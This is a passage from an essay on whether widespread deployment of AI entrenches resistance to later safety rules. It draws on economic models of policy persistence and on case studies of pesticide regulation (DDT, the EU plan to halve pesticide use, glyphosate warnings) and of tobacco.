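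Fading attention may be less of a problem for AI than for most subjects, because wide use keeps AI in the news. Freitas-Groff found that the first vote mattered less for measures that had received more press coverage. Supporters of a failed measure also often try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used a similar design to study local votes on conserving land. Places where a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed.

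Freitas-Groff's findings are averages across hundreds of policies, so feedback could still be strong for a few of them. Most of the findings also come from referendums, where voters decide directly. Organised groups have more chances to bargain over the details in a legislature, and Freitas-Groff noticed that proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. Such weakening is one of the outcomes the claim about AI predicts, although he did not trace it to groups that had come to depend on the absence of a rule.

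### From public programmes to private products

Almost all of this research concerns what governments provide, whereas companies deploy most AI as a product they sell. American health insurance, which many people get through an employer, is a useful intermediate case. Jacob Hacker argued in *The Divided Welfare State* (2002) that private benefits like this also shape later politics, because people come to expect them and politicians then have strong reasons to keep them.

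In 2013, insurers sent cancellation notices to millions of Americans whose private policies fell short of the Affordable Care Act's standards. After an outcry, the Obama administration allowed insurers to renew many of these policies if state regulators agreed. This was a form of grandfathering, which means exempting what is already in use from a new rule. The episode is close to what we would expect with AI if the claim is right, since the government set a standard for a private product and existing customers' anger helped to weaken it. However, these customers could hold the government to President Obama's public promise that people who liked their insurance could keep it, while AI subscribers have no comparable promise.

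Another part of the same law, which let people under 26 stay on their parents' insurance, was popular and widely used but had almost no political effect. Jacqueline Chattopadhyay found no resulting increase in turnout among young people. The likely reason is that they saw a private insurer and a parent paying the premium, and hardly noticed the government's part.

Users of AI are in a similar position. They credit the developer with the product and barely notice the government's decision to leave it alone. Private deployment may therefore do little to change people's politics while nothing threatens it. If the government withdraws the product, users suddenly notice the government's role and may react strongly. A survey taken before any such threat could miss this potential reaction.

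A defender of the theory could reply that having no rule is also a policy, and that some groups benefit from it. When a government doesn't require testing, developers save the cost of tests, their customers get new models sooner, and other people bear the risk. On this view, companies that gain from the lack of regulation resemble veterans who gain from a pension law.

The reply is right that the absence of a rule can last as long as a rule, as the referendums that narrowly failed show, but it makes the theory too broad. Every product on sale benefits from the absence of a law against it, yet most never gain a political following. Umbrellas, for example, have no real lobby, though a ban would annoy nearly everyone. To predict which products will have defenders, the theory has to include the features that gave pensions theirs, and private deployment lacks several of them.

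Veterans' pensions were an official benefit. Veterans could argue that the nation owed them a pension for their service, and the law defined them as a group with a common claim. AI users instead have a contract with a company, which may raise the price or retire the model. They include programmers, students and insurance firms, who have little else in common. These users may come to regard AI as normal, but they have a harder time arguing that the government owes it to them.

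Pensions also had an agency to defend them. Social Security's officials protected the programme before it had many beneficiaries, and they had expertise, a budget and a reputation for public service. No agency exists to keep a private AI model on the market. Its developer can defend it and may have more money to do so, but lawmakers know that the developer profits if the model stays available. A government department that uses the model would be a closer equivalent to the Social Security agency.

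Finally, customers who lose one AI model can usually switch to a rival's, which many will find easier than a political campaign. A pensioner who loses Social Security can't get it from another supplier, so protest is the only remedy. The analogy with pensions is therefore weakest for the recall of a single model, and closest for rules that remove a whole class of systems and leave no rival.

A legislature could make the resemblance much closer by passing a law that shields AI companies from lawsuits or forbids states from regulating them. The law would give the companies an official benefit, and anyone who wanted a stricter rule would first need the votes to repeal it.

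## Why a benefit is defended harder than it was sought

Farm subsidies in the United States outlasted the rural poverty that had justified them. The usual explanation is that farmers organised to defend the subsidies. But Coate and Morris (1995) pointed out in *Policy Persistence* that farmers with enough influence to keep a subsidy presumably have enough to obtain one. They would then receive it today even if no earlier government had introduced it, so its introduction can't explain its survival.

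The claim about AI has the same gap, because insurers strong enough to block a safety rule after buying AI agents might have been able to block it before. Economists have suggested that people may fight harder for something because they have spent money on using it, because they have learned that they gain from it, or simply because they now have it.

### Money already spent

In Coate and Morris's model, a firm chooses in each of two periods between two lines of business, such as exporting and making goods that compete with imports. Each switch costs *s*, for expenses such as new machinery. A government policy, such as a tariff, makes competing with imports more profitable, but it costs the public more than it gives the firm. Before the second period, the firm can offer the policymaker a political contribution in return for the policy. The policymaker cares about both society's total wealth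 and their own income.

Suppose exporting earns the firm 10 per period, in millions of dollars. Competing with imports earns it 14 with the tariff and 6 without it. The tariff costs the public 12, *s* is 3, and the policymaker will sacrifice $2 of society's wealth for $1 of personal income.

If the firm is still exporting when the second period begins, a tariff would lead it to switch and earn 14 − 3 = 11. Without a tariff it would keep exporting and earn 10, so it would pay at most 1 for the policy. Society would have 10 without the tariff and 11 − 12 = −1 with it, a loss of 11. The policymaker therefore wants 11/2 = 5.5, which the firm won't pay.

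If the firm switched during the first period, it earns 14 with the tariff. Without the tariff, it has to spend 3 on switching back and ends up with 7, so it would now pay up to 7 to keep the policy. Society would have 7 without the tariff and 14 − 12 = 2 with it, so the loss is only 5 and the policymaker's price is 2.5. The firm pays this price, so the tariff stays.

| | Firm has not yet switched | Firm has switched |
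|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the policy | 11 | 14 |
| Firm's profit without it | 10 | 7 |
| Most the firm would pay | 1 | 7 |
| Policymaker's price | 5.5 | 2.5 |

In general, once the firm has switched, it will pay 2*s* more to keep the policy than it would have paid to get it. Half of this is the cost of switching, which it no longer has to pay. The other half is the cost of switching back, which it would have to pay if the policy ended.

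Switching must also be worthwhile for the firm. If there is a tariff in the first period, switching earns 14 − 3 in that period and 14 − 2.5 in the next, a total of 22.5, compared with 20 for exporting throughout. Without a first-period tariff, switching earns only 14.5 in total, so the firm keeps exporting. The tariff therefore exists in the second period only if it existed in the first, even though the firm's influence is the same in both cases. This fills the gap in the usual explanation.

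For AI, the "policy" is the absence of a safety rule. The insurance company earns 10 with human assessors, 14 with an agent that can read all its files, and 6 if it keeps the agent but a rule bars it from most of them. Reorganising costs 3, and leaked records cost claimants 12. Before buying the agent, the company would pay too little to stop the rule, but afterwards it would pay more than enough. No legislature has to choose the absence of a rule, because there is none when a new product arrives. Coate and Morris's main result doesn't depend on why the first policy was in place.

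The policymaker's price falls because society would now lose more if the agent were withdrawn, but the rule would still leave society better off by 5. Coate and Morris assume that ending the policy always makes society better off, so their model can explain why a good rule fails but doesn't cover cases where users are right to resist a bad rule.

In the same example, a short suspension might not undo the effect. Suppose the government imposes the rule for one period on a company that already uses the agent. If the company goes back to human assessors, it earns 7 and then 10, for a total of 17. If it keeps using the restricted agent, it earns 6, pays 2.5 to have the rule lifted, and then earns 14, for a slightly higher total of 17.5.

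A policymaker who foresees all this may also turn down something useful. Coate and Morris show that one may never introduce a policy that would benefit everyone for one period, knowing that it would remain in place after it became harmful. A health minister might similarly refuse a promising one-year trial of unrestricted AI agents in hospitals, fearing that nobody could end it.

### When sunk investment makes no difference

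Coate and Morris point out that the effect disappears if switching costs nothing. With *s* at zero, the firm in the example would pay up to 4 for the policy and the policymaker would want 4, whether or not the firm had already switched. Many individual users of AI are close to this position. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has spent almost nothing on using it and would lose only the recipes. The insurance company has contracts to honour and would have to find assessors. Money spent on acquiring the benefit itself also counts, as it did for tobacco growers who bought production quotas from other farmers.

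The result also depends on an assumption Coate and Morris take from Olson, that the public is unorganised. If citizens could bargain as one body, they would pay up to 12 to end the policy, while the firm would pay only 7 to keep it. The model therefore leaves out any opposing constituency. If deployment also gives claimants' groups or trade unions a reason to organise, the company's extra 6 may not be enough.

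The policymaker must also care about both society and personal income. If the policymaker would give up only 0.5 of society's wealth for 1 of personal income, the price after switching would be 10, more than the firm would pay. If the policymaker would give up 20, the firm could buy the policy for 0.55 even before switching. Earlier deployment affects the outcome in this model only when the policymaker's willingness to trade society's wealth for personal income falls between such extremes. The model also rules out the possibility that voters might respond to the first period by electing somebody harder to persuade.

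Several firms may fail to secure a policy where one firm would succeed, because each can leave the others to pay, as Olson argued. Suppose ten firms would each pay up to 0.7 to keep the policy, and the price is 2.5. None would pay that alone. But if each has promised 0.25, none gains by backing out, because the policy would then end. Before the firms switch, they would together pay at most 1 against a price of 5.5, so coordination would not help them. Having a policy may also make coordination easier. Coate and Morris mention an argument that a policy can show its beneficiaries who else benefits.

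### Finding out who gains

People may also change their minds about a reform because they have found out how it affects them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can shift majority opinion from opposing a reform to supporting it, even if everyone is rational and nobody has sunk costs.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to allow AI agents in their industry. Sixty would gain $200 each and forty would lose $200 each. Forty of the winners know they will win. The other sixty people know only that twenty of them will gain and forty will lose. Each of these sixty expects to lose about $67, because (20 × 200 − 40 × 200)/60 = −66.7. They all vote against the proposal, and it fails 60 to 40.

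Now suppose the agents are deployed anyway and everyone learns whether they gained or lost. The 20 who turn out to have gained join the 40 who always knew they would, and a proposal to ban the agents fails by 60 votes to 40.

This fits the claim about AI, since a ban that would have passed before deployment fails afterwards. Yet the early ban would have been a mistake, because deployment makes the 100 voters $4,000 better off in total. People may resist a late rule because of what they have learned, not because they have become dependent. However, that total covers only these voters and the effects they have had time to notice. It leaves out harm to people outside the industry and any small risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

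Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade policy. Authoritarian governments opened South Korea and Taiwan to trade in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, against the wishes of business. In each country, business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. AI companies also deploy their products without a vote, so a majority may come to support a deployment that most people opposed beforehand.

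Deployment can also have the opposite effect and create a majority for regulation. Suppose ten people know that they will gain $300 from AI agents. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain $300 and seventy will lose $67, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the ninety can expect to gain about $15, so all 100 people vote to deploy the agents. Once people learn whether they gained or lost, the seventy losers outnumber the thirty winners and vote for a ban.

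Fernandez and Rodrik argued that these two errors don't cancel out. Voters who wrongly accept a change discover the mistake and can reverse it, but voters who wrongly reject one learn nothing and will probably reject it again. This creates a bias towards whatever already exists, which is no AI before deployment and AI without the rule afterwards. A testing requirement proposed in year five is also a change with uncertain winners. Firms that would pass the tests easily and gain customers may oppose it because they don't know they would pass.

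In *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment on the article, Ciccone showed that the losers may not reverse the change after all, because some of them will have paid to adapt to it. Suppose a translator earns $100,000 a year. After AI arrives, translators who carry on as before earn $90,000, and those who retrain to edit AI translations earn $105,000 but pay $20,000 once for the training. Over two years, the translator would earn $200,000 without AI, $180,000 by carrying on, and $190,000 by retraining. The translator would have voted to keep AI out, but once it has arrived, retraining is the better choice. In the second year, a ban would cut the retrained translator's income from $105,000 to $100,000, even if the old work returned at once. The translator therefore votes against the ban, despite being $10,000 worse off over the two years than if AI had never come.

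Ciccone's argument combines the theory of uncertainty with that of Coate and Morris. It weakens the inference that people who resist a rule have benefited from AI, because people harmed by AI may still defend it if they have already paid the cost of adjusting. In a variant of the model where switching industries costs nothing, Ciccone found that the people harmed by a change do reverse it.

He also noted an advantage of voting before anyone knows who will win. If none of the 100 voters in the first example knew, each would expect to gain $40, and all would vote in favour. People who know nothing about their own position have reason to vote for whatever is best on average. The mistake in the example arises because some already know that they will gain and the rest can infer that their own odds are poor. An early vote on AI rules might therefore be fairer than a later one, but only if it comes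 before the main winners know who they are. AI developers and their investors can usually tell before launch that they will gain.

### Loss aversion and the endowment effect

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Researchers measure it with a coefficient, which is 2 for somebody who will risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least $200. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more when one owns it. Economists have often explained this effect by loss aversion, reasoning that an owner counts giving the thing up as a loss.

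If this also applies to access to AI, it could make a rule fail without anybody spending money or learning anything. Suppose AI is worth $20 a month to somebody who doesn't have it, and a rule that removed it would give them $30 a month in protection from fraud. Before they have AI, they would support the rule. Once they have it, a coefficient of 2 makes losing the $20 feel like losing $40, so they oppose the same rule.

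Loss aversion can also strengthen the side that wants rules. An illustrator who loses commissions to AI may press for rules harder than a customer who gained the same amount resists them. The outcome depends on which group regards its position as the normal one. Coate and Morris found explanations based on loss aversion plausible in some cases but criticized them for yielding few predictions, since it is hard to say in general what people will treat as the status quo.

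The evidence for loss aversion looks weaker than it did until recently. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, so people weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. But many experiments had used students. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues) surveyed 3,000 people representative of the US population, with real money at stake. About half were willing to take gambles that could lose them money and on average would, whereas earlier studies had typically found 70–90% of participants to be loss averse.

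The endowment effect itself has held up better. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, added an experiment to a long-running survey of German households. Interviewers gave each household either a towel or a notebook with a pen, chosen at random and worth about 5 euros. At the end of the interview, they offered to swap it for the other item. About half should have accepted, because random assignment gave about half the item they liked less. Only 32% did. People who swapped were also more likely to own shares and to move home within Germany the following year, which suggests the reluctance to swap is related to larger decisions.

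Loss aversion may not be the cause, though. Fehr and Kübler found no connection between people's refusal to swap and their loss aversion, as measured by hypothetical gambles. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) found an endowment effect among 4,000 American adults but little sign that it was related to loss aversion.

Researchers also disagree about whether people compare their situation with what they have or with what they expected. In the first case, anyone with access to AI should resist losing it, while in the second, somebody who always knew that access might end should mind less. Fehr and Kübler tested the effect of expectations by telling half the households at the start that they would be able to swap, but this made no difference to how many did. Heffetz and List also found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce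 the endowment effect.

*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such results. About three quarters of the study's 1,524 subjects were loss averse, but a quarter were gain-seeking, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. In theory, changing people's expectations should push these two groups in opposite directions, so an average over both may show little effect.

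One of their experiments tested this with pairs of small objects, such as a thermos and a picnic mat. The researchers used one pair to measure each person's attitude to losses, then gave the person an object from a different pair and offered a swap. Some people knew there was a 50% chance they would have to swap regardless of their choice. This gives a loss-averse person a reason to agree, because agreeing settles which object they will have. The chance of a forced swap did make loss-averse subjects more willing to agree, and it made gain-seeking subjects less willing. In a second experiment, about paid work, gain-seeking subjects responded more weakly than loss-averse ones but in the same direction, which the theory doesn't predict.

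In the work experiment, attitudes to losses measured from gambles did not predict how people responded when their expected earnings changed, but attitudes measured from work choices did. A person may be loss averse about one kind of thing and not another, so other studies may have found no link between loss aversion and the endowment effect because their gambles measured the wrong attitude.

For AI, the safest conclusion is that many people are reluctant to give up what they have, though the reasons are unsettled. The participants in these experiments weren't deciding whether to support a law, and towels are easier to give up than a tool someone uses every day. Loss aversion could still matter politically if the population were evenly split, because a protest needs only some of the users. It is probably less important for companies. Heffetz and List note that researchers have found that the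 endowment effect shrinks or disappears among people with trading experience, and a purchasing manager who replaces suppliers every year has plenty of that experience.

### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that some users will resist a rule more after deployment than before, so resistance alone can't distinguish them. They make different predictions about who will resist and when.

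| | Money already spent | Learning who gains | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should change position most | Those who spent most on adapting | Those who expected to lose but gained | Anyone with access, even if it was free |
| When resistance should grow | As spending accumulates | As results become known | Soon after people get access |
| What people harmed by AI should do | Defend it if they have paid to adapt | Support rules | Support rules strongly |

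Timing is one of the clearer ways to test whether loss aversion or sunk investment drives resistance to AI rules. In the German experiment, people were reluctant to part with a towel by the end of an interview. If loss aversion drives the resistance, most of it should appear in the first weeks of use. Opposition that keeps growing for years, and grows fastest where companies are rebuilding their operations, would point to sunk investment. Coate and Morris predict that policies should persist more where people have sunk more money into using them.

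A trial in one region could isolate the effect of information on people in another. Suppose hospitals in the first region use an AI agent for two years and publish the results, including which kinds of staff gained and lost. If doctors in the second region then change their views without having used the agent, learning the results is enough to explain the change. Sunk investment and loss aversion would not explain it, because these doctors have neither spent nor received anything.

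Compensation should also work better against resistance that comes from sunk investment. If the government pays the insurance company's cost of changing back, the company has much less reason to resist. The same payment would do little to win over someone who has discovered that AI makes them better off every month, since they would still lose that gain.

Loss aversion gives present users little reason to resist a limit on training, unless they already expect a better model next year and would see its absence as a loss. But investors who have already paid for data centres are in the same position as Coate and Morris's firm after it has switched, so they will probably fight the limit even though the public has never used the models it would prevent.

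## Pesticides: dependence, compensation and farmers' protests

Farmers have used synthetic pesticides on a large scale since the 1940s, and governments have tried to restrict some of them for much of that time. Those attempts are a good test of whether reliance on a product blocks later rules. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) examines why farmers kept relying mainly on chemicals to control pests when many people claimed that another method was better.

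The other method is integrated pest management. The farmer monitors the pests in a field, tolerates some damage, and acts only when the expected loss is greater than the cost of preventing it. Chemicals are one of several tools, along with rotating crops and protecting the insects that eat pests.

### How spraying drives out the alternative

In Arthur's model of lock-in, each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next person. Spraying also makes the rival method, integrated pest management, less effective, because many insecticides kill the wasps and spiders that eat pests. Wolff and Recke (2000), building on Cowan and Gunby, explain in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* how this harms neighbouring farms. Spray drifts onto their land, and their useful insects die when they fly onto the sprayed farm.

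Suppose ten farms share a valley. A farmer who sprays earns $100 an acre, whatever the others do. A farmer who relies on natural enemies earns $120 an acre if nobody else sprays, but $5 less for each neighbour who does. If all ten spray, a farmer who stops alone earns $120 − 9 × $5 = $75, so nobody stops. If all ten stopped together, each would gain $20 an acre. A farmer earns more by stopping only if at least six neighbours have stopped too.

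In this example, farmers should want a ban on spraying because it would make every one of them better off. In practice, they would also have to pay to switch methods and couldn't be sure the new one would work.

Research had made the chemical method cheaper and better understood. *Why farmers continue to use pesticides despite environmental, health and sustainability costs* (Wilson and Tisdell, 2000) reports Cowan and Gunby's count of articles in the *Journal of Economic Entomology*. The share that tested pesticides rose from 58% in 1937 to 76% in 1947, while the share on the general biology of insects fell from 33% to 17%. Farmers who wanted credit for integrated pest management also often had trouble persuading lenders to finance anything but pesticides.

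Stopping can also leave a farm worse off than if it had never sprayed. Wilson and Tisdell explain that pests may become resistant to a chemical after it has killed their natural enemies. When the farmer stops using it, the pests can multiply beyond their original numbers. In one set of tests on rice, 16 of 39 insecticides led to a resurgence of the brown planthopper, the pest they were supposed to control.

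In Ghana, farmers once left land unplanted for several years to keep pests down. Population growth made this harder, and subsidised pesticides were an easy replacement. According to Wolff and Recke, by the time the harm became clear, farmers had lost much of their knowledge of other methods and could not return to the old system. Wolff and Recke recommend starting the move away from pesticides with all the tomato growers in one area, because scattered farms would keep losing their useful insects to neighbours' spraying.

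### Where farmers did switch

Cowan and Gunby examined cotton in Texas and citrus in Israel. In southern Texas, the tobacco budworm, a caterpillar that attacks cotton, had become resistant to the main insecticides by the late 1960s. Spraying no longer protected the crop, so growers had much less to lose by changing methods. Many switched to varieties that ripened before the pests were most numerous, and destroyed the stalks after harvest so fewer insects survived the winter.

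Israeli citrus growers had a good substitute for pesticides against one of their main pests, a sap-sucking insect called the Florida red scale. *Biological and integrated control of citrus pests in Israel* (Rosen, 1967) reports that an introduced parasite controlled it in the main growing areas. Researchers then spent a decade extending the approach to other pests. *A Case History* (Rössler and Rosen, 1990) describes the eventual programme, which still used chemicals but chose them or applied them in ways that spared useful insects. The programme also treated fruit after harvest to correct cosmetic damage, so growers didn't have to spray for perfect skins.

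Arizona's cotton growers needed both new insecticides and agreements with neighbouring growers to control whiteflies, which move between cotton, melons and vegetables. *50 years of the ICC & Moving AZ Forward* (Ellsworth, 2009) attributes their success to insecticides introduced in 1996 that killed whiteflies more selectively, followed by agreements among growers of all three crops by 2000.

Farmers can therefore escape this kind of lock-in, but they usually need help. *Are community-based approaches to manage herbicide resistance wisdom or folly*, published in Choices, points to joint campaigns against the boll weevil in the American South and the pink bollworm in California, which took considerable time and investment but saved farmers money in the long run. These campaigns aimed to eradicate a pest, not to give up chemicals, but they show that farmers can act together when somebody organises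 and pays for it.

The political record suggests that farmers' reliance on a pesticide delays rules against it most where substitutes are poor, and that users can matter as much as manufacturers. It does not show that farmers who depend on a pesticide will defeat a rule against it.

### The American ban on DDT

DDT was one of the most widely used insecticides in the United States after 1945. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled DDT's remaining uses on crops in June 1972. By then, most of the farmers who had relied on it had stopped using it. Annual use had fallen from a peak of about 80 million pounds in 1959 to under 12 million in the early 1970s, according to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). Insects had become resistant, better pesticides had appeared, and the public had grown worried about damage to wildlife, especially after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*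 (1962).

Government restrictions had also reduced DDT use, starting with the easier cases. Between 1967 and 1970, the Department of Agriculture cancelled approval for uses such as killing house flies and spraying cabbages, and then for use on 50 food crops. Its policy was to end uses that were not essential to human health and had safe, effective substitutes. Over 80% of the DDT still in use in 1970–72 was applied to cotton.

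The companies that depended on DDT fought its final cancellation. Montrose Chemical Corporation, the only remaining manufacturer of the basic chemical, requested a scientific review. Thirty-one firms that turned it into finished products obtained a seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses. The Department of Agriculture sided with the firms. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group whose lawsuit had led a court to order EPA to begin the cancellation, opposed them. The industry appealed the decision and lost in December 1973.

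The order exempted exports, which softened the ban's effect on the industry. American companies exported about 35 million pounds of DDT in 1972, roughly three times what the country used at home. The EPA also delayed the ban until the end of the year so that farmers could move to other pesticides and learn to use them safely, according to its *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972).

The availability of substitutes strongly influenced EPA's later decisions on DDT. In 1973 and 1974, EPA let farmers in Washington and Idaho use DDT against the pea leaf weevil because it found no other practical and effective product. It first refused to let the Forest Service spray DDT against the tussock moth, then agreed in 1974 after concluding that no effective alternative existed. In 1975, it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton because it found no substantial new evidence on the risks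 of DDT or the need for it.

DDT was banned after it had come into wide use, which is evidence against the claim that deployment makes strict rules impossible. In 1963, a presidential advisory committee recommended phasing out DDT, but the ban came nine years later. Reliance on DDT may still have contributed to that delay, though legal procedure and scientific argument caused some of it.

DDT's defenders also argued, reasonably, that the alternatives were more dangerous to the people who applied them. Several of the main substitutes were highly toxic organophosphates, so EPA and the Department of Agriculture ran a training programme.

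The closest parallel in AI is recalling a single model. Withdrawing every AI agent at once would be more like banning DDT in 1959, when its use peaked.

### Paying for cancelled pesticides

In October 1972, four months after the DDT decision, Congress amended the main federal pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). The amended law required the government to compensate people who held stocks of a pesticide that EPA had suspended as an imminent hazard and then cancelled.

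Suspension is faster and more severe than cancellation. When EPA only cancels a product, the manufacturer can keep selling it while contesting the decision. Cancellation hearings took more than 1,000 days on average, according to *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States. The duty to pay therefore discouraged suspension, the quicker way to remove a dangerous product.

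The cost of compensation also grew as a pesticide became more widely used. The government might owe $1 million if EPA suspended a new pesticide when farmers and dealers held $1 million worth of it, and $100 million if EPA waited until they held $100 million worth, although the chemical was no safer. Wide use could therefore make a rule less likely even if nobody lobbied against it. It is hard to know how many suspensions this prevented, because the agency was also slow for other reasons. Its special procedure for speeding up decisions on the most worrying pesticides sometimes took over a decade.

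In 1988, Congress narrowed the government's duty to pay compensation, after attempts to amend the law had failed in 1982 and 1986. The bill passed once its sponsors had dropped more controversial matters, such as groundwater contamination (Ferguson and Gray, 1989, *1988 FIFRA Amendments*). Under current law, the government generally can't compensate a manufacturer unless Congress approves money for that case, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Sellers must refund dealers for stock the dealers can no longer use or resell, unless the sellers warned them in writing that they would not give refunds.

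Farmers kept stronger protection than chemical companies. The GovInfo text of the law gives end users their own right to compensation, paid from a standing federal fund. Congress may have treated farmers better because they are a more sympathetic constituency. It may also have thought this fair, since a farmer with stocks of a banned product had less reason than its maker to know the risks.

Even this protection covers only the pesticide itself, not the cost of new machinery or of learning another way to control pests. In Coate and Morris's model, a firm fights to keep a policy partly because of such costs of changing back, so a refund for unused stock would remove only some of the resistance.

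### The European plan to halve pesticide use

In June 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation to halve the use and risk of chemical pesticides in the EU by 2030. It would also have banned them in sensitive areas such as public parks, and required farmers to record how they applied integrated pest management. Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, objected that farmers would lose chemicals before they had workable alternatives. National governments asked the Commission to further analyse the effects on food production, which had become a greater concern after Russia invaded Ukraine.

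The European Parliament rejected the proposal on 22 November 2023, by 299 votes to 207 with 121 abstentions. Opponents had already weakened the text through amendments, and some members who favoured the original plan refused to support what remained. The vote therefore doesn't measure how many members wanted no new limits.

The largest protests came afterwards. In January 2024, farmers in several countries blocked roads with tractors, and on 1 February they drove tractors into Brussels during a meeting of EU leaders. Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would withdraw the proposal.

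Pesticides were only one of the farmers' complaints, and some farmers might have joined the protests for other reasons. In Germany, the immediate cause was a government plan to end tax relief on farm diesel. French farmers also objected to fuel taxes, along with low prices, paperwork and a proposed trade agreement with South America. In Poland, many farmers wanted to stop cheap imports of Ukrainian grain.

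The protests can't have caused the parliamentary defeat two months earlier, although established farm organisations had lobbied against the plan throughout. But the protests may have persuaded the Commission to abandon the plan when governments could still, in principle, have continued negotiating. Withdrawing the stalled proposal was also a concession that cost no public money, unlike lower fuel taxes or higher subsidies.

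Farmers still mattered a great deal. Pesticide manufacturers also opposed the plan, but they could hardly have organised mass tractor protests in Brussels. The farmers already had organisations, equipment and a shared identity, so they could add pesticides to a broader campaign with little extra effort. In the same weeks, the French government suspended its own national plan to reduce pesticide use.

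This case fits the claim about AI better than the DDT ban does, because users who relied on a whole class of products helped stop a rule that would have restricted it. But it doesn't show that the same rule would have passed earlier. The EU had required member states to promote integrated pest management since 2009, but had set no binding EU-wide target for reducing pesticides. Support for a target grew as evidence of harm to insects and water accumulated, so the delay helped put the proposal on the agenda as well as creating opposition to it.

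### Glyphosate and the cancer warning

Glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, is a herbicide that kills most plants. In the 1990s, seed companies introduced crops that could survive it, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. By 2017, these crops covered 94% of American soybean land and 89% of corn land.

Desquilbet, Bullock and D'Arcangelo (2019), in *A discussion of the market and policy failures*, interviewed 24 people, including farmers, researchers and regulators, about farmers' reliance on herbicides in the Midwest. The farmers had good reasons for it. A sprayer can cross a field at 15 miles an hour, while a machine that digs out weeds between the rows must go at 5 to 7, and the driver has to watch constantly that it doesn't dig up the crop. One farmer said of glyphosate, "It worked, it flat worked."

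Farms had then changed in ways that made other ways of controlling weeds harder. Many had grown larger, and manufacturers had little reason to develop better weeding machines. One farmer still owned a weeder that covered six rows, but his newer planter covered sixteen. Growing oats or alfalfa between other crops would help control weeds, but many farms no longer kept animals that could eat these crops and had no local buyers for them.

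Some weeds have since become resistant to glyphosate. Companies responded with crops that also tolerate older herbicides such as dicamba, which can drift onto a neighbour's fields and injure ordinary soybeans. The neighbour then has a reason to buy tolerant seed too, much as in Cowan and Gunby's account of insecticides.

Lock-in explains only part of this. Desquilbet and colleagues point out that corn and soybeans suit the region and that skilled labour is expensive, which would favour herbicides even if farmers were starting afresh. They also conjecture that farmers' existing equipment makes stricter herbicide rules politically harder to pass.

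The recent American fight over glyphosate is about whether labels must carry a cancer warning, rather than whether to ban the chemical. A Missouri jury awarded damages to John Durnell, who developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after long exposure to Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, because the company had not warned users that the product might cause cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen, but the EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning. The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, bars states from imposing labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones.

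The Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two on 25 June 2026, Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. In her dissent, Justice Jackson argued that adding a cancer warning would not conflict with federal law, according to NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) explains that the decision bars claims based on the lack of a health warning that EPA had assessed and found unnecessary, but the decision does not declare glyphosate safe.

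Farm groups supported the company. RFD-TV's *Supreme Court Backs Federal Pesticide Label Authority Nationwide* reports the American Soybean Association's argument that different warnings in each state could threaten farmers' access to important products. The threat came from the lawsuits, since a few extra words on a bottle would cost a farmer almost nothing. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, had said it might stop selling glyphosate if the lawsuits continued, so farmers could lose the product because of the manufacturer's liability.

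The farmers may be right about that loss. The Breakthrough Institute's *Supreme Court Ruling Helps Preserve Farmers' Access to Glyphosate* (2026) argues that other ways of controlling weeds cost more and do more harm. But this argument against losing glyphosate doesn't address whether people who use it should know of a possible cancer risk.

The ruling is weak evidence that reliance on a product defeats rules about it, because the judges were interpreting a statute and the farm groups' support may have made no difference. The actions of elected politicians are stronger evidence. In 2025, North Dakota and Georgia passed laws that protect pesticide makers from some claims over missing warnings. President Trump later signed an order to increase domestic production of glyphosate, although it angered part of the Make America Healthy Again movement, which had supported him. Members of the movement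 were among the protesters outside the Supreme Court in April.

Nearly seven in ten people in a Politico poll that month also supported greater restrictions on pesticides, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). Most of them have only a small stake in the issue, whereas a soybean grower may have planned the whole farm around glyphosate. EPA could still require a cancer warning, and Congress could still let states require one, but supporters of either change now have to win in Washington, where the growers and the manufacturer are already well organised.

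## Tobacco: growers, smokers, states and vapers

Farmers and pesticide makers usually wanted the same thing from regulators, so it is hard to tell whose opposition mattered more. The comparison is easier with tobacco because cigarette companies, tobacco farmers, smokers and the state governments that took a share of the proceeds often wanted different things. Vapers, who inhale nicotine from electronic cigarettes, have also behaved quite differently from smokers.

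### The companies and Congress

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. About four in ten American adults smoked at the time. That summer the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, ordered the companies to warn on packs and in advertisements that smoking may cause death from cancer. Congress overrode the order in 1965 with a law that suited the companies better. It required only a milder warning on packs, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and no warning in advertisements for the next four years. It also barred state and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on packs.

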